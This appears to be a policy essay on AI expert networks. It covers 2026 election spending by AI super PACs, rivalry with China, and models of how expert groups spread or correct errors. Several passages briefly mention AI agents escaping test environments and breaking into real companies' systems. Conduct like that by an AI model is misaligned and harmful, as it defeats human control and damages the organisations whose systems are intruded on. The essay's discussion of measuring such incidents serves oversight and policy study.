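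By 6 November, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million over the campaign. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, attributes $27.9 million to the industry's side and $44.4 million to groups that wanted stricter rules. The second figure includes spending by both people worried about catastrophe and populists who object mainly to the companies' power.

| Campaign groups | Main donors | Results in November |
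|---|---|---|
| **Leading the Future** | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman of OpenAI, who gave $25 million each or as a couple | Lost all three competitive races it chose |
| **Public First** | Anthropic, through a nonprofit, with Amodei and some of the company's researchers | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| **Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together** | AI industry employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Every candidate they targeted lost |

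According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The winners it had supported included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI laws and will now sit in Congress.

However, win rates are a bad measure of what campaign money achieves. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, used the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group whose methods Leading the Future had copied. Fairshake boasted of winning about 92 per cent of its races, but it had won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

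The populists' perfect record needs similar caution. Gage counts 11 defeats out of 11, but this includes Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups targeted him, so ten candidates lost. Nine were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. Measuring the effect of the money would require comparing the swing in these districts with the swing in similar districts where the groups spent nothing. The New York primary is slightly better evidence, since no national wave favoured either Democrat, and the stricter side's candidate lost there.

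### Did the experts lead public opinion?

Sacks cited a survey in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and he attributed the difference to "propaganda money". He offered no evidence that Americans who had heard more from the network trusted AI less. China and the United States also differ in their press, their economies and what people can safely tell a pollster, which could also explain the gap.

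The November vote suggests that much of voters' anger came from concerns other than those the network had spent a decade warning about. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and 56 per cent of respondents to NBC's exit poll said that AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). In victory speeches collected in *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026), Sherrod Brown of Ohio said that he did not work for data centres, and Annie Andrews of South Carolina attacked billionaires.

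The network's own concern had nevertheless reached the public. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63 per cent of Americans thought that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. People are unlikely to have developed that fear from their electricity bills. Pollsters ask about it partly because researchers spent years insisting that it was a serious possibility, which is a kind of agenda setting. The incidents of 2026 then made the possibility easier to believe, and the administration's attacks gave it more publicity. Forlini observes that hostility to AI seemed to grow after the attacks began.

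The experts therefore probably led opinion on AI catastrophe but had little to do with the revolt against data centres. Most politicians followed the voters. Two days after the election, Sean Spicer, once Trump's press secretary, wrote in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (2026) that his party had lost the argument over AI and should make the September accord law. Years of briefings had produced few such statements from Trump's allies.

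### Did rivalry with China defeat the network?

In *Existential Risk*, a thesis at the College of William & Mary, Kalish (2025) asked why the AI safety movement had failed to gain lasting influence in either the United States or China. The thesis covered both countries from 2015 to 2024 and concluded that the movement had many of the features of an epistemic community, but that competition between great powers had limited it. Kalish argued that governments can push aside even a strong community of experts when its aims conflict with their ideas of power and technological dominance.

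Much of what happened afterwards fits this account. In September 2026, Trump said the race with China would have a winner and a loser and no "second place". His government had just agreed with President Xi Jinping to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, somewhat like the nuclear hotline of 1963. But Trump told reporters he had not wanted to do more because America was leading.

Rivalry cannot explain the timing, though. The United States and China were already competing fiercely when Biden signed his order in October 2023. By January 2025, the party in power and its advisers had changed. Those advisers were also not simply responding to the rivalry as a fact. Transformer has documented how Silicon Valley executives had promoted the idea of a race in advertisements, essays and white papers, and many of those executives stood to gain from lighter rules.

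The rivalry with China also helped some of the network's ideas succeed. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American export controls on AI chips largely to the belief that a country could exploit choke points in a rival's technology, and to "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI by controlling the hardware, which the network's researchers had developed. Officials adopted the part of compute governance that would slow China but were less interested in the part that would restrain American companies.

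The history of arms control fits Kalish's explanation even less well. The Cold War was a more dangerous rivalry than this one, yet it gave the arms controllers their influence. American leaders listened to them because they had come to doubt that anyone could win a nuclear war, whereas Trump's officials think that somebody will win the AI race. Leaders' belief that they can win seems to block cooperation more than rivalry itself does, and that belief can change. If the incidents of 2026 get worse, both governments may conclude that it is not worth winning a race to build systems neither can control.

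China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes how joint research on AI governance intensified during Trump's second term while cooperation on policy broke down. The Pugwash scientists had likewise worked together before the Cold War superpowers were ready to negotiate. Kalish was right that rivalry limits what experts can achieve, but it has tended to block some of their ideas rather than all of them.

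### Can experts campaign and still be experts?

In Haas's table, a shared belief about causes separates an epistemic community from an interest group, so campaigning alone does not turn one into the other. The arms controllers, for example, testified against missile defence and wrote for the public, and the ozone chemists held a press conference with an environmental group.

The coalition that opposed the industry in 2026 was, as a whole, an interest group, because its members shared an opponent but not a theory. Some fear that AI will escape human control. Others, in Gage's description, think the problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself, and voters in Ohio wanted to keep a data centre out of their county. Experts may win by bargaining for allies, as James Sebenius thought, but this also gives them allies who will not care if the theory turns out to be wrong.

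Haas expected experts to withdraw from a debate when the evidence turned against them. A super PAC cannot easily do this, because its donors have paid for a result and its candidates have made promises. The risk for the network is that officials will become as suspicious of its researchers as they are of super PACs. Most of these researchers work for charities that are not allowed to campaign, but they share funders, friends and sometimes former employers with the people who do.

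Separating research money from campaign money only partly solves the problem. Sledge reports that Anthropic stipulated that its gift to Public First's nonprofit must not be spent on elections. But if a nonprofit receives $20 million on these terms and $10 million from other donors without conditions, it can pay for its staff and research from the first gift, which frees the whole $10 million for campaigns. A cleaner arrangement would give research groups and campaign groups different boards and, where possible, different donors, and have both publish who funds them.

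The researchers would also need to say in advance what would change their minds. For instance, they might name a rate at which AI agents break out of test environments, and promise to recommend lighter rules if more capable models stayed below it for two years. They would have to publish results that helped the industry as readily as results that hurt it.

Outsiders should help check the network's conclusions. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) wants AI regulation but does not want this network to design it. Greenwood compares AI with drones, for which governments relied on aviation safety experts and engineers who had spent years studying realistic accidents. The comparison was less apt when AI had caused few accidents to study, but agents have now broken into real companies' systems. People who investigate crashes and industrial disasters could examine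 the same evidence as the network and say whether they reach the same conclusions.

The network will find it hardest to repair its standing with Republicans, because Public First backed candidates of both parties but had much more success with Democrats. The network's researchers now have allies in the majority, many of whom promised voters they would fight data centres. If the researchers are still acting as experts, they will tell these allies that blocking a data centre in one Ohio county does almost nothing to stop an AI agent from escaping its test environment.

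## When expert networks improve policy and when they spread an error

An expert network can be honest with its allies and still be wrong. The damage then depends largely on how soon somebody finds the mistake and whether governments can still change course. The eight cases differ widely on both points:

| Case | How soon events can correct the experts | Independent measurement | Rival experts with access | Funders and disciplines | Can the rule change? |
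|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arms controllers** | Perhaps never, on nuclear war | Of interceptors, not of deterrence | Yes | Government and universities; physics, economics, mathematics | Yes, by amendment or withdrawal |
| **Ozone scientists** | Every spring | Yes, from the ground, aircraft and satellites | Partly, through industry | Several governments and industry; chemistry, physics, later engineering | Yes, with regular reviews |
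| **Bank supervisors** | Only in a crisis | Little, as banks estimated their own risks | Yes, but with little political support | Public bodies and banks; mainly economics and statistics | Yes, but large changes took years |
| **British pandemic advisers** | In the next large outbreak | Exercises tested the plan, not its premise | No | One government; mainly biomedicine | Yes, but nobody updated the plan |
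| **AI policy network** | Months for current systems, unknown for a catastrophe | Some, but little replication | Yes | One funder gives about half; computing, law, defence | Varies by country |
| **Compute thresholds** | About two years | Outsiders can estimate the computation | A few critics, and industry | A few researchers from one network | In the EU by the Commission, in California only by a new law |
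| **Safety institutes and reports** | Months for current systems | Yes, on models that companies provide | Some, on the UN panel | Governments; mainly computing, broader at the UN | New reports appear, but no law has to follow them |
| **American political fight** | Two years for votes, unknown for AI risk | Incidents and polls | Yes, in the White House | A few large donors on each side | Yes, as the main accord is voluntary |

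Eight cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and several conditions occurred together. The ozone scientists had nearly all of them in their favour. The arms controllers lacked the first, yet the treaty they inspired lasted thirty years, and nobody knows for certain whether their theory was right. A network with an unfavourable row may still be right, but any mistake it makes will probably last longer.

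### How mistakes come to light

Ozone scientists could test a new explanation every spring, while arms controllers never had a decisive test of their "imaginary" science. Bank supervisors were arguably worse off than either group, because each calm year made their models look better.

Someone also has to take measurements. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the members Haas identified, lists Joseph Farman, who reported the ozone hole, alongside Rowland, Molina and NASA's Watson. His readings were still independent because they did not rely on the community's models, whereas value at risk came from the models that bank supervisors were supposed to check. Whether a community's theory can influence the data seems to matter more than who belongs to the community.

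*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) sets a demanding standard, under which a result is valid when different scientists find the same thing using different methods and data. By that standard, five governments that cite the same report are relying on a single piece of evidence.

Rival experts can supply criticism that a network lacks, as the two communities of nuclear strategists did for Washington. British pandemic planners had no such rivals. But rivals need more than access to policymakers, as the critics of the Basel rules found.

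The range of disciplines matters for a similar reason. Haas noted other scholars' warning that favoring specialists in one field, such as engineering, can lead to bad decisions because they may neglect other disciplines or the policy's social purpose. The ozone panels, which included members from industry, avoided this better than Britain's biomedical committees did. The four historical cases provide less evidence about whether the number of funders matters, because public money paid for much of the expertise in both the successes and the failures.

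Finally, governments need a way to act on what they learn. The Montreal Protocol's regular reviews mattered because the science changed a good deal after 1987, as *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003) describes. The European compute threshold has not changed.

### One adviser or four

Suppose a policy succeeds 55 per cent of the time and the alternative 50 per cent. An adviser who doesn't know these rates watches ten trials of the policy and rejects it if fewer than half succeed. The adviser has about a 26 per cent chance of seeing four or fewer successes and wrongly rejecting the better policy.

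If four governments all rely on this adviser, they all err together 26 per cent of the time. If each has its own adviser with ten separate trials, the chance that all four err is 0.26⁴, or about 0.5 per cent. Two other arrangements are also worth comparing:

| Arrangement | Chance that a given government errs | Chance that all four err |
|---|---|---|
| **One adviser, ten trials** | 26% | 26% |
| **Four advisers, ten separate trials each** | 26% | 0.5% |
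| **Four advisers who pool their 40 trials** | 21% | 21% |
| **One well-funded adviser, 400 trials** | 2% | 2% |

With separate advisers, at least one of the four governments will almost certainly keep the better policy, and the others can learn from its results. Separate advice does not make any single government safer, and it raises from 26 to 70 per cent the chance that at least one of them errs. Pooling the trials helps each government slightly but makes it more than 40 times as likely that all four will fail together.

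The example leaves out the value of coordination. Some policies, such as a ban on a gas that spreads around the world, work only if everyone adopts them. If the four governments share one adviser, they all accept the better policy 74 per cent of the time. If each has a separate adviser, all four accept it only 30 per cent of the time.

Separate advisers may also all be less well informed than a shared one. The last row of the table shows that a single adviser with 400 trials errs so rarely that most governments would do better to share it, even though the risk of a common failure is four times higher than with separate advisers. This matters in AI because few people can test the most advanced models, and a small country may not be able to hire any of them. The 0.5 per cent figure also assumes that the advisers err independently, which is unlikely if they share the same training.

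Governments can also stop judging independently when they watch one another. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, explains this with a game in which players take turns to draw three marbles from a bag and announce whether they think it holds more red or more blue. Each player sees only their own marbles but hears the earlier announcements. Suppose the first player says red, which means they drew at least two reds. A later player who draws two blues and one red has evidence that is at best evenly balanced, and will probably say red too. Further announcements of "red" then reveal very little about what anyone drew.

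Everyone in this game reasons well, yet the group can settle on the wrong colour even when the players' combined draws point to the right one. Laboratory experiments have largely confirmed that groups waste information in this way, though some players trust their own draw and so help later players. A government that adopts a rule because three others have done so is in much the same position as the later players. It would learn more by asking the other three for their evidence than by counting their decisions.

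### Why more communication can make a group less reliable

In the example of the four governments, each adviser made one decision and stopped. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, asked what happens when researchers go on learning from their own results and from one another's. He began with four medical researchers and a new treatment:

1. The researchers put the chance that the new treatment is better than the old one at 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent. Only the last two think it worth trying.
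2. The new treatment is in fact better, but both trials go slightly badly. Each result is one and a half times as likely if the treatment is worse than if it is better.
3. All four researchers hear both results and lower their estimates to about 18, 30, 32 and 46 per cent.
4. Nobody tries the new treatment again. Work on the old one reveals nothing about the new one, so they never discover their mistake.

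The chance of this bad luck is 16 per cent. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about the other trial, her estimate would have fallen only to about 56 per cent, and she would have run another trial.

Zollman's full model is a "two-armed bandit", named after slot machines. One option is known to succeed half the time. The other succeeds either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent of the time, and the researchers don't know which. They start with random beliefs. In each round they run 1,000 trials of the option they prefer, then use Bayes's rule to update their beliefs on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. The simulation ends when everyone has abandoned the uncertain option or everyone is almost sure that it is better.

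Zollman ran this simulation 10,000 times for each of several networks. When the uncertain option was better, researchers arranged in a ring, each hearing from only two neighbours, discovered this more often than researchers who all heard from one another. In a ring, a run of unlucky results reaches only a few people, and the rest keep testing. But good results also spread slowly, so the ring took much longer to find the better option. Among all possible networks of six people, four of the five most reliable had the minimum number of connections needed to link everyone, while the five fastest were completely or almost completely connected.

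Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with a wider range of settings. The ring's advantage was noticeable only when the two options were very similar, the group was small and each round produced little data. For ten researchers, the advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original tiny difference, the fully connected group was right in 99.12 per cent of runs and the ring in all of them, but the fully connected group took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977. If each round lasted a month, the fully connected group would take less than two years and the ring about 165.

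They also found it odd to recommend that people share less data when good data are scarce. Groups can avoid settling too early in other ways, for example by having some stubborn or exploratory members who keep testing the less popular option, or by demanding more data before anyone draws a conclusion. Zollman's result is better read as showing that a group benefits when several ideas survive long enough for a fair test. Communicating less is only one way to achieve that, and a rather wasteful one. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that many apparently different aids to group problem solving work by keeping several ideas under consideration for longer.

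Experiments with people offer some support. Zollman's 2025 review cites several in which limiting information sometimes helped groups search for solutions to difficult problems. Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes one in which the best arrangement was to let people see one another's answers every third round. They explored on their own in between but could still copy a good solution.

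### Is AI policy such a case?

AI policy seems to meet all three of Rosenstock and colleagues' conditions. The effects of rival policies are hard to tell apart, only a few governments are trying any of them, and serious incidents are still too rare to provide much data. But Rosenstock and colleagues warned that nobody knows which real communities resemble the model, so the match is a reason to be cautious about early consensus, not a prediction that it will be wrong.

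How well the model fits depends on the policy question, because it assumes that anyone who tries an option gets evidence about it. Nobody can run repeated trials of a policy against human extinction, so changing how experts communicate will not correct a mistake about that in time. Other questions in AI policy turned out to be fairly easy. The weakness of compute thresholds, for example, was plain within about two years. Governments did not need more isolated experts to see it, but they did need to change the rule.

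Zollman's argument applies best to questions in between, such as whether compulsory audits reduce the number of incidents or whether licensing drives developers abroad. Several years of different national rules would produce useful evidence on these questions, and adopting a single standard early would prevent that.

Groups may also disagree because they see different parts of the world. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates the eighteenth-century dispute over what happens when things burn. Under the phlogiston theory, burning substances release something and should lose mass, while under the oxygen theory they can gain it. Eight simulated observers measured the gas that burning took up, for which both theories made the same prediction in the simulation. Another eight measured the change in mass, for which the predictions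 differed. When the observers shared only what they expected under each theory, those who measured gas went on favouring phlogiston. They switched to oxygen only when the observers also shared how strongly the evidence had led them to favour each theory.

Researchers who study discrimination by today's systems and researchers who study AI agents escaping from test environments might similarly read each other's findings for years without agreeing on which danger should take priority. Comparing how well each group's theory had predicted events would probably help more than exchanging more findings. In the simulation, the observers whose confidence spread also had the decisive evidence, but a confident group that was wrong could spread its error in the same way.

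### Remedies and their costs

Independent measurement has the strongest evidence behind it, which comes from the contrast between the ozone models and the banks' models. It is expensive because somebody has to fund years of unremarkable readings, and it requires AI companies to let outsiders examine valuable secrets. Measurement cannot settle questions about systems that do not exist yet. For existing systems, governments would gain more from two teams using different methods than from two teams repeating the same test.

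The case for having several funders is more theoretical. Zollman's review describes exploration as a public good, because the researcher who tests an unpromising idea bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit. Researchers will therefore do too little of it unless somebody pays them to. Several funders would help only if they backed different ideas. One funder that supported critics of its own theory might do more good than five that favored the same people. Either way, some money will go to bad ideas, and separate funders will sometimes pay for the same work twice.

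*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment on dissent in which 135 groups of three people chose among four job candidates. In most groups, each member knew things the others did not, and they could identify the best candidate only by combining what they knew. When all three began by favouring the same wrong candidate, 7 per cent of groups chose the best one. When they disagreed but were all wrong, 26 per cent did, a difference that was only just statistically significant. When they disagreed and one of them was right, 62 per cent did. Disagreement made the discussions about 70 per cent longer.

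The groups in this experiment already had the information they needed, and dissent helped them use it. But dissent could not have supplied a fact that nobody in the room knew, which is what it takes to correct a shared blind spot. The group members also really disagreed. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth said that someone who truly believes something different stimulates other people's thinking in a way that role-playing doesn't. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews in which an appointed devil's advocate improved decisions, so pretended dissent is probably better than none.

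Getting anyone to listen is harder. After Israel failed to foresee the 1973 war, its army set up a permanent unit to challenge intelligence assessments. In the three weeks before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, the unit's head warned four times that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Two of the warnings were written and went to all the senior decision makers. They ignored both, and the unit had by then shrunk to a handful of people (The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later*).

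Officials can learn to discount people whose job is to disagree, including red teams. Suppose a dissent unit challenges 50 assessments a year and only one of those assessments is wrong. An official who ignores every challenge will be right 49 times out of 50 but will miss the one error. It might help to give dissenters a limited power, such as the right to order an inexpensive test or a second look at the data, even when they don't win the argument.

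Published minority views cost less than a standing unit and show a minister that the experts disagree. Nobody in the eight cases tested whether they improve decisions, though the hiring experiment suggests that it helps if someone argues for the right option by name. The main danger is false balance. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) adds policymakers to a model like Zollman's, and a propagandist who observes all the scientists and communicates with all the policymakers. In the example of the 55 per cent policy, about 26 of every 100 honest ten-trial studies would make the better policy look worse than the alternative, and a lobbyist could mislead a minister without inventing anything by sending only those 26.

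A panel can reduce this danger by publishing how many members hold each view, what evidence they rely on and what would change their minds. If 38 of 40 members accept a finding, the panel should report that two do not and explain why, without giving the two as much space as the majority.

The Montreal Protocol is evidence for requiring governments to review their rules, but a right to review is much weaker than a duty. Adler credits the arms controllers with suggesting reviews of the ABM Treaty after it was signed and conditions for leaving it. The treaty's text, reproduced in *Arms Control Discourse*, set up a joint commission to consider changes in the strategic situation and proposals for amendments. Neither country could amend the treaty alone, however, and the United States eventually left. The European Commission does have a duty to update its compute threshold when necessary, but it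 has been able to put off deciding when an update is necessary.

An expiry date makes delay harder, because the rule lapses unless legislators renew it. This protects the public from an obsolete rule, but it also lets any group that can block a vote end a good one. Companies may also put off spending on safety if they expect the rule to lapse. For a technical figure such as a compute threshold, a better compromise may be to set a date by which the regulator must publicly confirm or replace the number, and to keep the old number in force until it does. The duty to test dangerous models would then not depend on legislators agreeing in time.
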